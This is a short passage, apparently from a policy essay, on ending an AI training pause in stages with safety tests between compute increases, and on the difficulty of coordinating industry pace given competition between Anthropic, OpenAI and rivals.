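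Governments or companies could also end a pause in stages, letting training compute rise a step at a time with safety tests in between, which would preserve some of the warning that critics fear losing. Competition makes a staged return difficult for one company acting alone. Anthropic has called for the whole industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace, but neither its own pause nor OpenAI's tested whether rivals would keep to such an arrangement.
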